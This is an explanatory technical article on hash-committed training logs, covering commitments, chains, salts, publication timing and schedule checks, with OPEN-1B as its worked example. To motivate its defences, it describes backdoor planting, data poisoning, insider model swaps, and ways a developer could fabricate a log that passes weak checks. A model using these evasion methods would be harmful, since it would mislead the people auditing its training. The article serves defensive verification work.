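# Hash-Committed Training Logs and What Their Loss, Gradient-Norm and Learning-Rate Values Can Verify

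## What a training log records and what a verifier wants to learn from it

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, over thousands or millions of small steps. A training log records each step. In a hash-committed training log, the developer publishes short cryptographic fingerprints (hashes) of the model's state and of the data as training proceeds, so it can't rewrite the record later without being noticed. The log may also include three numbers for each step: the loss, the gradient norm and the learning rate. Another party can then check, with little computation, whether the record fits the training plan the developer announced beforehand and which steps look abnormal.

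Such a record is needed because one generally cannot work out from a network's final weights what happened during training, as Berghoff (2020) pointed out in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Tests on the finished model will probably also miss the effects of data that an attacker crafted to manipulate it.

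Hash-committed training logs combine several published designs, which differ in what they record and how much work they leave to the verifier. No standard protocol has this name.

### One training step

Each training step uses a batch, a small sample of the training data. The program measures how badly the model does on the batch, works out whether to raise or lower each weight to improve the result, and changes the weights slightly. A model with two weights is enough to show the arithmetic.

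Suppose a model predicts y as a·x + b, with current weights a = 2 and b = 1. The batch holds two examples, x = 2 with correct answer 4 and x = 1 with correct answer 1. The model predicts 5 and 3, so its errors are 1 and 2. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. Here it is the mean squared error, (1² + 2²)/2 = 2.5. (For a language model, it is the average surprise per token, measured in nats.) The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, which is 4 for a and 3 for b. Its norm, or overall size, is √(4² + 3²) = 5.

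Developers often limit that size so that one unusual batch cannot change the weights too much. If the limit is 1, this gradient is five times too long, so the program scales it down to (0.8, 0.6). This is called clipping. The learning rate then sets how far the weights move. At a learning rate of 0.1, the program subtracts 0.08 from a and 0.06 from b, leaving a = 1.92 and b = 0.94, and the loss on the same batch drops to about 2.03. For this step, the log records a loss of 2.5, a gradient norm of 5 (or 1, if the developer records it after clipping) and a learning rate of 0.1.

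*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) writes the step without clipping as Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η·∇L, where W is the weights, η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the average loss over the batch. Most optimizers used in practice extend this rule by keeping running averages of past gradients and moving the weights by those averages. If the optimizer in the example carries an average of (0, 1) from earlier steps, keeps nine tenths of it and adds one tenth of the new clipped gradient, the average becomes (0.08, 0.96). The same learning rate then takes the weights to a = 1.992 and b = 0.904. The line in the log would be the same as before, although the resulting weights are different.

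The three reported values summarise a step but don't determine it, so a log also needs hashes of the training state, meaning the weights, the optimizer's averages and anything else needed to continue the run exactly, such as random seeds and the place in the data order. A saved copy of that state is a checkpoint.

A verifier cannot look up the correct values, because two valid runs of the same procedure end at different weights if they start from different random weights. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reports this for the checking of training runs in science. Only short stretches of training can be repeated closely. A few steps from the same starting state, on the same batches, give the same results apart from small rounding differences in the hardware.

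### Hashes, commitments, chains and trees

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits whether the input is a single number or a one-terabyte checkpoint. Anyone who hashes the same data with the same function gets the same string. Changing the last digit of one weight gives a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

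These properties make a commitment possible. The prover publishes the hash now and reveals the data later, and the verifier hashes the data and checks that the two hashes match. A bare hash can leak what it covers when there are few possibilities. Somebody who suspects a learning rate of 0.1 or 0.01 can hash both and see which one matches. To prevent this, *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which uses a training ledger to price training data, mixes a random number into the weights before hashing them. The random number hides the weights, and the hash function stops the prover from substituting different ones later.

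A hash chain links the records in order. Each new hash covers the previous hash and the new record, hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ recordₜ), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. If the prover changes record 300, every hash from number 300 onwards changes too. A verifier can detect this only if someone other than the prover holds one of the original hashes from that point on. Otherwise, the prover can recompute the hashes and present the altered log as the original. The designs therefore have the prover sign or timestamp the hashes, or post them to a public ledger.

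A Merkle tree lets the prover reveal one record while keeping the others hidden. The prover hashes each record, then hashes the results together in pairs, level by level, up to a single root, which it publishes. To reveal a record, the prover hands over that record and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path to the root. For a log of about a million steps, the prover supplies 20 neighbouring hashes.

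### Provers, verifiers and four settings

The prover trains the model and keeps the log, and the verifier checks the log. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) treats the prover as a "covert adversary", which may gain by breaking the rules but will break them only if it can still appear compliant. That describes most of the parties below reasonably well, though they differ a good deal in what the verifier is allowed to see and how much the prover would spend on a convincing fake.

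A company that wants a specialised model often hires a cloud provider to train it. This is the most convenient case for a verifier, because the client set the task and so already has the data, the starting model and the schedule to compare with the provider's record. The provider may depart from the agreed training to save computation or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, test their checks against providers that drop part of a batch, apply out-of-date gradients, compute at lower precision than agreed or tamper with the data. Benchmarks on the returned model are a weak defence, since in their experiments an attacker changed selected predictions while the overall benchmark score hardly moved.

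In science, the verifier can be another researcher or anyone else. In Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, a scientist posts a full description of each candidate run to a shared ledger before training it. A second scientist then trains under the same description and judges the submitted record. The ledger keeps both rejected and accepted attempts. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) focuses mainly on undeclared data, such as test questions that got into the training set and inflated a result. Its verifier has far less computing power than the trainer and so cannot repeat the run.

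The prover and the verifier can be colleagues at the same AI company. Employees already have access, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions a Chinese press account, cited by Reuters, of an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by changing code. Even leading developers admit that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, single out the model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the legitimate one with it. Checking a deployed model for a swap is straightforward, because its weights can be hashed and compared with a reference. During training, however, the weights change at every step, so no stable reference exists. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing some or all of the weights,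 gradients, optimizer state, hyperparameters, loss, random seeds and data batches for each step, but concede that this would probably create serious storage problems. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* also pairs protection against swaps with tamper-proof tracking of all training data. A log offers less protection against senior staff. Banerjee and Aarne note that executives can often override security controls and influence internal reviews, so a verifier employed by the company may be under the prover's authority.

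The last setting is rules on AI development, set by one government or agreed between states. According to Shavit, an inspector might want to confirm a run's total computation, whether its data included code for cyberattacks, and what share of its steps used reinforcement learning. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish checking that declared models were made as claimed from searching for undeclared computation. A training log bears on the first task but not the second, because an honest log of one run is no evidence against a second, secret run. The prover guards its data and weights closely, and may be a state that would pay for the same training twice to hide a violation. In an agreement between states, each state would often be both prover and verifier. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*,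 judge that states cannot verify rules on data-center computation today but could after five years of serious effort.

### A short history

In a 2020 paper, Berghoff recorded the training procedure in a hash tree. The leaves hold the network's design, the training algorithm, hashes of the data, the order in which training used the data, and the starting weights, and the prover signs the root. The verifier checks the signature and the hashes, then repeats the whole training run to see whether it produces the same final weights. Because few verifiers have the resources for that, Berghoff added a version with checkpoints, in which the verifier repeats only some stretches of training. This takes less computation, but only repeating everything gives certainty. Berghoff also described an attack on this version. Between two checkpoints, an attacker runs many more steps than the record states and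 fills them with poisoned data, which the verifier detects only if it happens to repeat that stretch.

Jia and colleagues proposed a similar record in 2021 for a different purpose, to settle who trained a model when two parties both claim it. Their Proof-of-Learning consists of the weights at regular intervals, the indices of the data in each batch, hashes of those data, and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Someone who stole only the final weights would lack this history, and Jia and colleagues argued that inventing one backwards from the result takes at least as much computation as training. The verifier re-runs selected stretches, preferring those where the weights changed most. The initial weights must also either pass a statistical test for randomness or come with an earlier proof. Otherwise a thief could take the finished model, train it for a few more steps,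 and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random initialization. Nguyen and colleagues report that later researchers constructed logs that pass this kind of check with less computation than honest training.

Shavit applied the idea to arms-control-style inspection in 2023. In this proposal, AI chips save hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments, and the developer must later produce a "training transcript" (hyperparameters, data in order, and checkpoints) that accounts for each saved hash. With the crudest false transcript, the developer would claim that the weights were a random starting point and that no training had happened yet. Shavit regards verifying a transcript as harder than Proof-of-Learning because the developer here knows the true history, can use it to build a false one, and may be willing to spend more than the original run cost. Shavit left finding a provably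 secure and efficient method as an open problem.

Later designs differ in what they record. Xu and colleagues record the step number, the batch's document identifiers, results on a validation set and a commitment to the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) chains a hash of each update together with the learning rate and an identifier for the schedule. Liu and Sharma build their record from hashes of a compressed sketch of the weights, of the optimizer state and of the data. Nguyen and colleagues collect 13 statistics per step, including loss and gradient norm, plus a gradient norm for every layer they track. The scientist submits these to the verifier and commits the checkpoints separately, once per pass through the data. Su and colleagues keep evidence only at the ends of intervals, which in one test were 2,000 steps long. A log with state hashes, loss, gradient norm and learning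 rate at every step combines parts of these designs. Banerjee and Aarne's list comes close to describing such a log, and they say it needs further research.

### Three separate claims

When a verifier accepts a log, the acceptance can mean any of three things:

1. Nobody altered the log after the prover committed to it.
2. The log's contents agree with one another and with the declared schedule, the plan for learning rate, batch size and the like that the prover stated before training.
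3. The log describes the computation that produced the released model.

Hashing answers the first question if the commitments were made in time. Arithmetic on the reported values answers much of the second. For example, the verifier can calculate what the learning rate should have been at step 5,000 and compare it with the entry. Xu and colleagues say explicitly that their ledger does not answer the third. Their auditor recomputes the hash of the dataset, follows the chain from start to end, compares the first and last weights with the expected ones and looks for inconsistent metrics, but these checks do not establish that the training was carried out correctly.

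The gap between the second claim and the third also exists in other sciences. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of wrong numbers in papers by AI research agents, cites statcheck, a tool psychologists used to recompute roughly 250,000 p-values from the test statistics printed beside them. About half of the papers contained at least one inconsistency. A paper that passes has consistent numbers, but the check cannot show whether the experiment produced them, because papers normally omit the raw output.

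Nguyen and colleagues describe one weakness of their own protocol in which a developer trains two models. The developer trains a clean model on the declared data and commits a truthful log of it, then trains a second model on other data and submits that one. The log is unaltered and fits the schedule at every step, but it describes the wrong model. To fix this, they propose checking that the hash at the end of each stretch of training matches the hash at the start of the next, and that the last hash matches the submitted weights.

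That repair stops a developer who keeps the truthful log as it is, but not one who invents the log. This developer writes the released model's hash into the last line, copies the learning rates from the schedule, makes up plausible losses and gradient norms, and fills the earlier lines with hashes of random data, repeating each hash where the next stretch begins. Because a hash of random data looks like any other hash, the verifier can detect the deception only by demanding the state behind one of those lines and trying to run the next step from it.

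## Writing the log and committing to it

A fabricated log goes undetected unless the verifier asks for the state behind a hash. Such a request is useful only if the log's format specifies exactly what each hash covers and the developer published the hashes before knowing which ones the verifier would ask about. The procedure below combines parts of several published designs, and no single system follows all of it.

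Most of the figures come from one real training run, described in *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026). The run produced a language model, also called OPEN-1B, with 1.61 billion weights, which the company Gensyn released in September 2026. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) using 48 GPUs in six machines, or nodes. The run took 80,957 steps, and the software hashed the training state at every step. Gensyn also published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and anyone can repeat a step on their own computer and get exactly the same bits.

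### Declaring the plan

The prover has to write down the learning-rate schedule before training, because a schedule written afterwards can be made to fit whatever happened. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the prover writes and hashes a manifest containing the data sources and licences, hashes of the data-preparation code, the rule for drawing batches, the optimizer's settings and the learning-rate schedule. A notary, such as a public registry, can record the manifest's hash before the first training step, together with hashes of the dataset and the starting weights.

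The prover computes nearly every hash in the log, so a verifier needs some hashes that don't depend on the prover's honesty during the run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two for AFTUNE, a system that lets clients audit a cloud provider that fine-tunes a model for them. The first is the hash of the training data, which the client computes itself. The second is the hash of the base model, which the provider publishes before any contract exists, when it cannot yet tailor a bad model to that client. The verifier can then test other hashes by re-running stretches of training that lead back to these two. These checks would not detect a base model with a backdoor aimed at all clients.

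For a model trained from scratch, the prover can publish the random seed, and anyone can regenerate the starting weights from it. All the randomness in OPEN-1B came from a single seed, 42.

Plans also change during long runs. A developer who decides at step 30,000 to lower the learning rate should append an amendment that states the change and the step at which it takes effect. The original manifest stays as it was, and the verifier can judge whether the change was justified.

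### Building a record

A compact record for one step could look like this:

| Field | Size |
|---|---|
| Step number | 4 bytes |
| Tokens consumed so far, counted in sequences of 4,096 | 4 bytes |
| Hash of the batch | 32 bytes |
| Hash of the training state before the step | 32 bytes |
| Hash of the training state after the step | 32 bytes |
| Loss, gradient norm and learning rate | 3 × 4 bytes |
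| Total | 116 bytes |

The log contains the token count because some schedules, including OPEN-1B's, set the learning rate by tokens consumed rather than step number. Counting in whole sequences keeps the total small enough to fit in four bytes.

The log's 80,957 records take up about 9.4 MB at 116 bytes each. A full checkpoint of OPEN-1B takes about 16 GB, because each of the 1.61 billion weights needs 2 bytes for itself and 4 bytes for each of the optimizer's two running averages. Keeping a checkpoint for every step would take about 1.3 million GB. The log is therefore easy to store and send, and nearly all the storage space goes to the checkpoints that the prover must keep in case the verifier asks for them.

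The batch hash should cover the text itself. In the training ledger of Xu and colleagues, the dataset root is a Merkle root over the documents' identifiers, although they elsewhere define it over the documents. Unless each identifier is itself a hash of the document, a data seller could change the text behind an identifier without changing the root. OPEN-1B's hash covers the contents of the batches, the weights, the optimizer's averages and the gradients. Another benefit of hashing the gradient is that the verifier can compute its norm without repeating the step, if the prover hands over the unclipped gradient.

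The state must also include the exact position in the data. For OPEN-1B, this means the number of documents taken so far from each source, the number of passes through each source, the state of the random number generator that picks the next source, and the tokens left over after the program cut the last document into sequences. Without the leftover tokens, every later batch would start in a slightly different place.

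Each "after" hash normally reappears as the next record's "before" hash. The repetition adds 32 bytes per record, but it lets the prover give the verifier the hashes from before and after a step by opening a single record. It also makes a gap between two records obvious.

Hashing too many fields also causes problems. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, kept a ledger of small reinforcement-learning runs. In an early version, the hash of each weight update also covered a counter and a label that had no effect on training, so two runs with identical updates had different hashes. Liu fixed this by hashing only the step number, the hash of the gradient and the hashes of the checkpoints before and after the update. Leaving out a field that does affect training is worse, because there are no false alarms to reveal the mistake. For example, if the state hash omits the optimizer's averages,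 a prover can alter them without changing the hash, and so change the weights that the next step produces.

### Recording the loss, gradient norm and learning rate

Two honest developers can easily write down different values for the same step, so the manifest has to define each value.

Whoever writes the log first has to decide which loss to record. OPEN-1B's training minimised the average surprise per token plus a small extra term, with a weight of 0.0001, that keeps the model's raw outputs from growing too large. A log could give either the sum or the average surprise alone. In both cases the program measures the loss before it changes the weights, so the value belongs with the "before" state. The learning rate should be the one the step used, not the one the program has already prepared for the next step.

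When training runs on several machines, their losses can be averaged in more than one way. If one machine processes 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another processes 3,000 tokens with an average loss of 3, the average over all tokens is 2.75, but the average of the two machines' averages is 2.5. The difference can be larger for gradient norms. If two machines compute the gradients (3, 4) and (3, −4), each gradient has a norm of 5, but their average, (3, 0), has a norm of 3. A log should contain the norm of the averaged gradient, since only that gradient updates the weights.

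Gensyn logged the gradient norm before clipping, which is more informative than the norm after clipping. OPEN-1B's clipping limit was 1, and its largest gradient norm was 7.06. A log of norms after clipping would show 1 both for that gradient and for one that barely exceeded the limit. A verifier can calculate the norm after clipping from the norm before clipping and the limit.

The number format limits what a verifier can notice. BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, has only 128 values between 2 and 4, about 0.016 apart, so slightly different losses would often look the same in the log. The 32-bit format has more than eight million values in the same range. OPEN-1B kept its weights in BF16 but computed its loss in 32 bits.

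Some values will be missing because the prover chose not to record them or because a step did not produce them. Zero is a poor marker for these, since a real value can be zero. While developing OPEN-1B, Gensyn found that an error in its low-precision attention code was producing gradients of exactly zero for one group of weights. The 32-bit format has millions of bit patterns that mean "not a number", and a log could reserve one for "absent". It would need a different pattern for a loss that was "not a number" because training had broken down. Software sometimes replaces one of these patterns with another, so a separate flag byte is safer. It would add 81 kB to the OPEN-1B log.

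The log also needs a record marked "skipped" for each update the program skips. Without one, a verifier could not tell a skipped update from a deleted line. In OPEN-1B, the rules for abnormal gradients made the program skip ten updates.

### Serialising and chaining the records

A hash function works on bytes, so the prover must turn each record into bytes in exactly one way. A program can write the same loss as 2.58, 2.580 or 2.58e0, and each version has a different hash. Fields also need clear boundaries, because step 12 and batch 3 written as text with nothing between them produce the same bytes as step 1 and batch 23. Fixed-width fields in a fixed order, as in the 116-byte record, avoid both problems.

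Xu and colleagues use JSON, a common text format, with the fields in a fixed order. They round the weights to eight decimal places before hashing so that small floating-point differences don't change the hash. This doesn't always work, because a weight close to a rounding boundary can still round either way. Rounding also weakens the commitment, since two states that differ only beyond the eighth decimal place can have the same hash. Jin and colleagues avoid rounding by separating two checks. The verifier first hashes the exact saved state to confirm that it is the one the prover committed to, then compares recomputed numbers with the saved ones, allowing a small tolerance for differences between machines.

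When Liu wrote the records in a readable format, with line breaks and indentation, they took up about 1.8 times as much space.

The prover then links the records. Write dₜ for the hash of the batch at step t, sₜ for the hash of the state after it, nₜ for the tokens consumed and vₜ for the three reported values. The chain is:

h₀ = H(manifest hash ‖ dataset hash ‖ s₀)

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ t ‖ nₜ ‖ dₜ ‖ sₜ₋₁ ‖ sₜ ‖ vₜ)

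Starting the chain from the manifest hash ties it to one declared schedule. Otherwise, the prover could later present the same chain with a different schedule.

Published chains differ most in what they put after hₜ₋₁. The only measurements in the chain of Xu and colleagues are the model's results on a validation set, data kept out of training. These results help a data buyer judge whether the data improved the model, but they are not the loss on the batch. The chain begins with the commitment to the starting weights alone, and the dataset root appears beside the chain in a final summary.

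*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* puts the learning rate inside the hash:

hₜ₊₁ = H(hₜ ‖ H(Δₜ) ‖ ηₜ ‖ metaₜ)

Here Δₜ is the change to the weights, ηₜ is the learning rate, and metaₜ contains the step, the epoch (the current pass through the data), a commitment to the batch and an identifier for the schedule. The prover cannot later claim a different learning rate for that step without breaking the chain. The formula includes neither loss nor gradient norm. The paper also uses hₜ for the hash of the weights at step t. The two must be different values, because the chain value depends on the whole history and not just on the weights at that step. A working log needs both the chain value and the weight hash. In this design, a separate cryptographic proof for each step, not the chain, shows that the prover computed the update correctly.

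A much lighter option is one signed statement for the whole run. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that developers use existing software-security tools to sign a set of training claims. The claims include a hash of the main settings (optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds), a checksum of the training log, the start and end times, and the hash of the finished model. The signature shows who made the claims, and the model's hash shows which file they describe, so nobody can attach them to another model. This is a position paper without experiments, and a single checksum doesn't let the verifier check one step without the whole log. The signed statement would fit well at the end of a chained log, with the last chain value as the checksum.

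Liu's chain covers every move in the simulated environment as well as every weight update. Liu tested the tamper check on a copied trace of 100,000 decisions, which came from trained agents rather than from training itself. Liu changed the reward in the first record and left the later hashes unchanged, and the checking program rejected the copy at step 1. This was an easy case, since a prover who controls the log would recompute the hashes too. Liu also notes that an intact chain does not show that the recording program recorded events accurately, that the training software had the stated settings, or that the record came from the procedure named in it.

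### Hiding values and opening them later

A developer may have good commercial reasons not to publish its loss curve. Donaghy and colleagues fitted a simple formula to OPEN-1B's loss as the number of tokens grew, and a competitor could do the same with any published curve to estimate how much the model would gain from more data. The curve can also reflect changes in the data. Donaghy and colleagues attributed occasional rises in OPEN-1B's training loss to the mix of data in the batches. Spikes in the gradient norm would show a competitor where training became unstable. The competitor would still have to be careful, because losses are not directly comparable between models with different training data or tokenizers.

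Even if the prover hides the loss, anyone with the token counts and timestamps can work out that OPEN-1B processed about 168,000 tokens per second for most of its run, and could have predicted when it would finish. For a secret project, the prover may want to give the token counts only to the verifier.

Publishing a bare hash of each loss would not keep the losses secret. A language model's loss often lies between 2 and 4, and there are only 2²³, or about 8.4 million, 32-bit floating-point numbers in that range. An attacker with an ordinary computer can hash all of them in seconds and look up each published hash in the resulting table. If the prover includes the step number in each hash, the attacker needs a new table for each step. For OPEN-1B that makes about 680 billion hashes, which a single modern GPU can compute in minutes. Hashing the loss and the gradient norm together would not keep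 them secret either. If the norm is also known to within a factor of two, each record has about 70 trillion possible combinations, which one GPU can hash in a few hours.

The solution is a secret random number like the one that Xu and colleagues mix into the weights, known as a salt:

c = H(salt ‖ value)

With a 256-bit salt, an attacker would have to guess both the loss and the salt, and there are too many possible salts to try. The prover reveals the salt only when it opens the value. Each value needs its own salt, because if all the losses shared one, opening a single loss would let the verifier guess the rest. The prover can derive each salt from one secret key, the step number and the field name, so it doesn't have to store them all. With a suitable derivation function, revealing one salt reveals nothing about the key or the other salts.

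Separate commitments also let the prover open some values and not others. It could publish every learning rate, open the gradient norms to an inspector and keep the losses closed unless there is a dispute. Replacing the three 4-byte values with three 32-byte commitments lengthens each record from 116 to 200 bytes, and OPEN-1B's log would grow to about 16 MB.

Training data can need salts too. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* hashes each example without one and puts the hashes in a Merkle tree. When the prover opens one example, it also reveals the hash of the example next to it. Someone who suspects a particular document is in the training set can hash it with its listed source and licence, then check whether the result matches the revealed hash. Omitting the salt is much less risky for hashes of the full training state because nobody can guess billions of weights, although anyone who already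 has a copy of the state can recognise its hash.

### Publishing while training is still running

A computer can recompute a hash chain of 80,957 short records in about a second, so a prover that publishes only the final hash can rewrite the log as often as it likes before publishing. By then it knows the final weights, the test results and perhaps which part of the run has attracted suspicion.

Regular publication takes away most of this freedom. Suppose the prover of a run like OPEN-1B publishes a hash every 1,000 steps, about every eight hours for most of the run. If an insider swaps in a poisoned model at step 60,000, the hashes of the log up to that point are already public. The insider cannot write a new history that leads smoothly to the poisoned weights, and has to connect them to a state whose hash other people already hold. The whole run would need only 81 published hashes.

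For each block of 1,000 records, the prover should publish the root of a Merkle tree along with the latest chain value. The chain fixes the order of the records, but to show that record 300 belongs to the chain value at step 1,000, the prover would also have to reveal the 700 records after it. With the tree, the prover only needs to reveal ten sibling hashes along with record 300.

The timestamp has to come from a source the prover doesn't control, such as a timestamping service or a public blockchain. It proves that the records existed by a certain time, but they could be much older. To rule that out, the prover can include an unpredictable number, such as the latest block hash of a public blockchain, in the first record of each 1,000-step block of the log. The prover must then have completed the chain for those steps between two known times, and the verifier can compare that interval with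 the speed of the declared hardware.

Not all designs do this. Xu and colleagues build their chain in the last stage of the process and leave blockchain timestamps to future work, so the chain protects the log only once the prover hands over the final summary. Tan and colleagues include start and end times among the signed claims, but these are the developer's own statements.

Jin and colleagues point out that sampling works only if the provider commits to its records before it can see which ones the client will check. They recommend that the client wait until training has finished to start checking. If it starts earlier, the provider can watch how often checks happen and which parts of the run they cover, then cheat where checks seem less likely. A client who can't wait should change its sampling method often, or choose at random with equal chances for every part. However, a client who waits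 may pay for weeks of bad training before finding out.

Someone fabricating a log can still publish hashes of random data every eight hours, but regular publication prevents them from later replacing that data with something that would pass a check.

### The cost of hashing

Chaining the records costs almost nothing. The expensive part is hashing the training state, because the hash function has to read every weight and every optimizer average. In OPEN-1B this took between 5.77 and 5.96 seconds per step. Donaghy and colleagues measured the cost on different numbers of nodes, with the same batch size each time:

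| Nodes | Share of running time spent on hashing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% |
| 2 | 9.3% |
| 4 | 16.7% |
| 6 | 21.4% |

Hashing takes a larger share of the time on more nodes because adding nodes speeds up training but not hashing. Each node holds a complete copy of the model, split between its eight GPUs, so every GPU hashes an eighth of the state however many nodes there are. A step with hashing took about 118 seconds on one node and 28 seconds on six. Over the full run on six nodes, hashing took about 5.5 of the 27.8 days of active training. In principle, the nodes could divide the hashing, since their copies of the weights should be identical.

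Much of the delay arises because OPEN-1B's software copied the state from the GPUs to the CPUs and hashed it there. Gensyn plans to hash on the GPUs and expects this to remove nearly all of the six seconds. Separately, the special arithmetic that makes each step exactly repeatable adds much more time than the hashing does.

AFTUNE already hashes on the GPU. An ordinary hash function such as SHA-256 reads its input from start to end, which leaves most of a GPU idle. Jin and colleagues therefore cut each array of numbers X into m chunks of equal size, hash all the chunks at the same time, and then hash the list of results on the main processor:

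H(X) = H(h₀ ‖ h₁ ‖ … ‖ hₘ₋₁)

If an array of 100 million numbers is split into chunks of 4,096, the GPU produces 24,415 chunk hashes. The main processor then hashes less than 1 MB of data instead of the 200 MB that the original array takes up in a 16-bit format. The chunk size must be part of the declared format, because splitting the same array into different chunks gives a different final hash.

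Even with this method, AFTUNE slowed training noticeably. It divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few steps, and hashes what passes across their edges rather than the full state at every step. With blocks of four layers and eight steps, fine-tuning took 17% longer for Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion weights, and 21% longer for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Extending the blocks to 16 steps reduced these figures to 11% and 18%. Hashing usually accounted for most of the extra time, because training has to wait until it finishes. These tests used a simple optimizer. With AdamW, which is more common for language models, the slowdown for Llama with eight-step blocks rose from 21% to 33%, because AdamW keeps extra averages that the system must also hash and save.

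The percentages are not directly comparable with OPEN-1B's because the two systems hash different things on different hardware. AFTUNE's steps were also short. Llama took only about half a second per step without the audit system, so even fast hashing took up a large share of the time.

A prover can also hash the state less often. Hashing once every 100 steps would have taken less than 0.3% of OPEN-1B's running time on six nodes, and the log could still contain the loss, gradient norm and learning rate for each step. But to check a step in the middle of an interval, the verifier might have to re-run dozens of earlier steps. Gensyn's *Verde*, a system for checking machine-learning work done on untrusted computers, likewise requires suppliers to store and hash only intermediate checkpoints. If a trainer and a verifier disagree about the result, the system finds the first step and operation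 where they differ, and a referee recomputes only that operation.

### Logging restarts

Long runs are usually interrupted, and engineering problems split OPEN-1B's run into seven segments. After each stop, Gensyn restarted from the latest checkpoint and repeated the steps between that checkpoint and the stop. The hashes of the repeated steps should match those from the previous segment, so Gensyn compared them to confirm that each restart was correct.

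When a restart repeats steps, the log should keep both versions. The prover appends a restart record with the segment number, the checkpoint's step and the hash of its state, and continues the chain from that record. Deleting the abandoned records would break the chain and hide information the verifier needs. If restarts always used checkpoints saved 100 steps apart, OPEN-1B's six restarts would have added fewer than 600 records, or about 70 kB.

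On ordinary hardware, hashes from repeated training steps usually won't match the originals, even if everyone is honest, because small rounding differences change some of the bits. The verifier can compare the losses and gradient norms from the two runs, and ask for both states if these values differ by more than rounding would explain.

Developers sometimes restart training deliberately when the loss suddenly rises, going back to an earlier checkpoint and skipping the batches that seem to have caused the problem. This changes the order of the data, so the restart record should give the reason and list the skipped batches. A dishonest prover could use this as an excuse to omit a stretch of training it wants to hide, or to train several versions from one checkpoint and report only the best. Regular publication makes this harder, because once the prover has published a root that covers the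 abandoned steps, the verifier can ask to see them.

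## Checking the learning rate and step count against the declared schedule

The learning rate is the only one of the three reported values that the verifier can calculate without the data or the weights. It depends only on the schedule and the step number, while loss and gradient norm depend on what the model has learned so far. Published designs fix the schedule at different times. In Jia and colleagues' Proof-of-Learning, the verifier receives the schedule with the finished proof, whereas in Su and colleagues' design, the task's public description sets the rate for every step before the provider starts.

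The verifier recalculates the learning rate for each record, compares it with the logged value, and checks that the number of steps fits the declared batch sizes. A laptop can do this in less than a second for a run of 80,957 steps.

### Schedule formulas

Most schedules start with a warmup, during which the rate rises in a straight line from about zero to its peak, because large early steps can destabilise a model with random weights. The rate then falls so that the weights can settle. Write n for the tokens consumed before the step, w for the tokens in the warmup, N for the total token budget, P for the peak rate and E for the final rate. During the warmup:

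η(n) = P · n/w

After the warmup, many developers use cosine decay, which falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end:

η(n) = E + ½ (P − E) · (1 + cos(π · (n − w)/(N − w)))

When n = w, the cosine is 1 and the rate is P. When n = N, the cosine is −1 and the rate is E.

Constant-then-decay schedules hold the rate at P until some point d and only then lower it, often in a straight line:

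η(n) = P for w ≤ n < d

η(n) = P − (P − E) · (n − d)/(N − d) for n ≥ d

Marin, an open project that documents its language-model training in public, used schedules of this kind, partly because it could keep training at a high rate without deciding in advance when to start the decay. This makes verification harder, because the verifier has no complete formula to check until the developer announces d. The rate also doesn't help to locate a step within the plateau, since all steps there have the same rate, whereas with cosine decay nearly every step has a different one.

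### Steps, tokens and parameter groups

The formulas also work with step numbers in place of tokens, but the two versions agree only if the batch size never changes. Some schedules mix the units, so the manifest has to state the unit for each part. For example, the plan for OPT-175B, a language model that Meta trained in 2021 and 2022, gave the warmup in steps (2,000) and the decay in tokens (300 billion) (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*).

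A run can also have several learning rates at once, because training software sorts the weights into parameter groups, each with its own settings. A 2023 training log on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists two rates for step 0, both 5 × 10⁻⁵. Groups often share a rate and differ only in some other setting. When their rates differ, a single rate field in the log is enough if the manifest gives each group a fixed multiple of a base rate. If the ratios change during training, each group needs its own field.

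### OPEN-1B's step count

OPEN-1B's batch size changed twice, at 4 billion and 360 billion tokens. Donaghy and colleagues give the three sizes, from which the verifier can calculate how many steps the run should have taken:

| Token range | Sequences per step | Tokens per step | Steps | Tokens consumed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 billion | 768 | 3,145,728 | 1,272 | 4,001,366,016 |
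| 4 to 360 billion | 1,152 | 4,718,592 | 75,446 | 360,000,258,048 |
| 360 to 400 billion | 2,304 | 9,437,184 | 4,239 | 400,004,481,024 |
| Total | | | 80,957 | |

The total matches the reported number of steps exactly, but only if the verifier rounds correctly. Dividing 4 billion by 3,145,728 gives 1,271.6, and a step can't stop partway through, so the first phase takes 1,272 steps and runs about 1.4 million tokens past the boundary. Those tokens count towards the second phase. A verifier who doesn't subtract them divides the full 356 billion by 4,718,592, gets 75,446.2, rounds up to 75,447 and ends with one step too many.

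The exact match also implies that the total includes the ten updates the program skipped because of abnormal gradients, and that their batches count as consumed. The data loader cuts the text into pieces of 4,097 tokens, because the model predicts each token from the ones before it and needs one extra as the last answer. The token count must still use 4,096 per sequence, since using 4,097 would make the run about 20 steps shorter.

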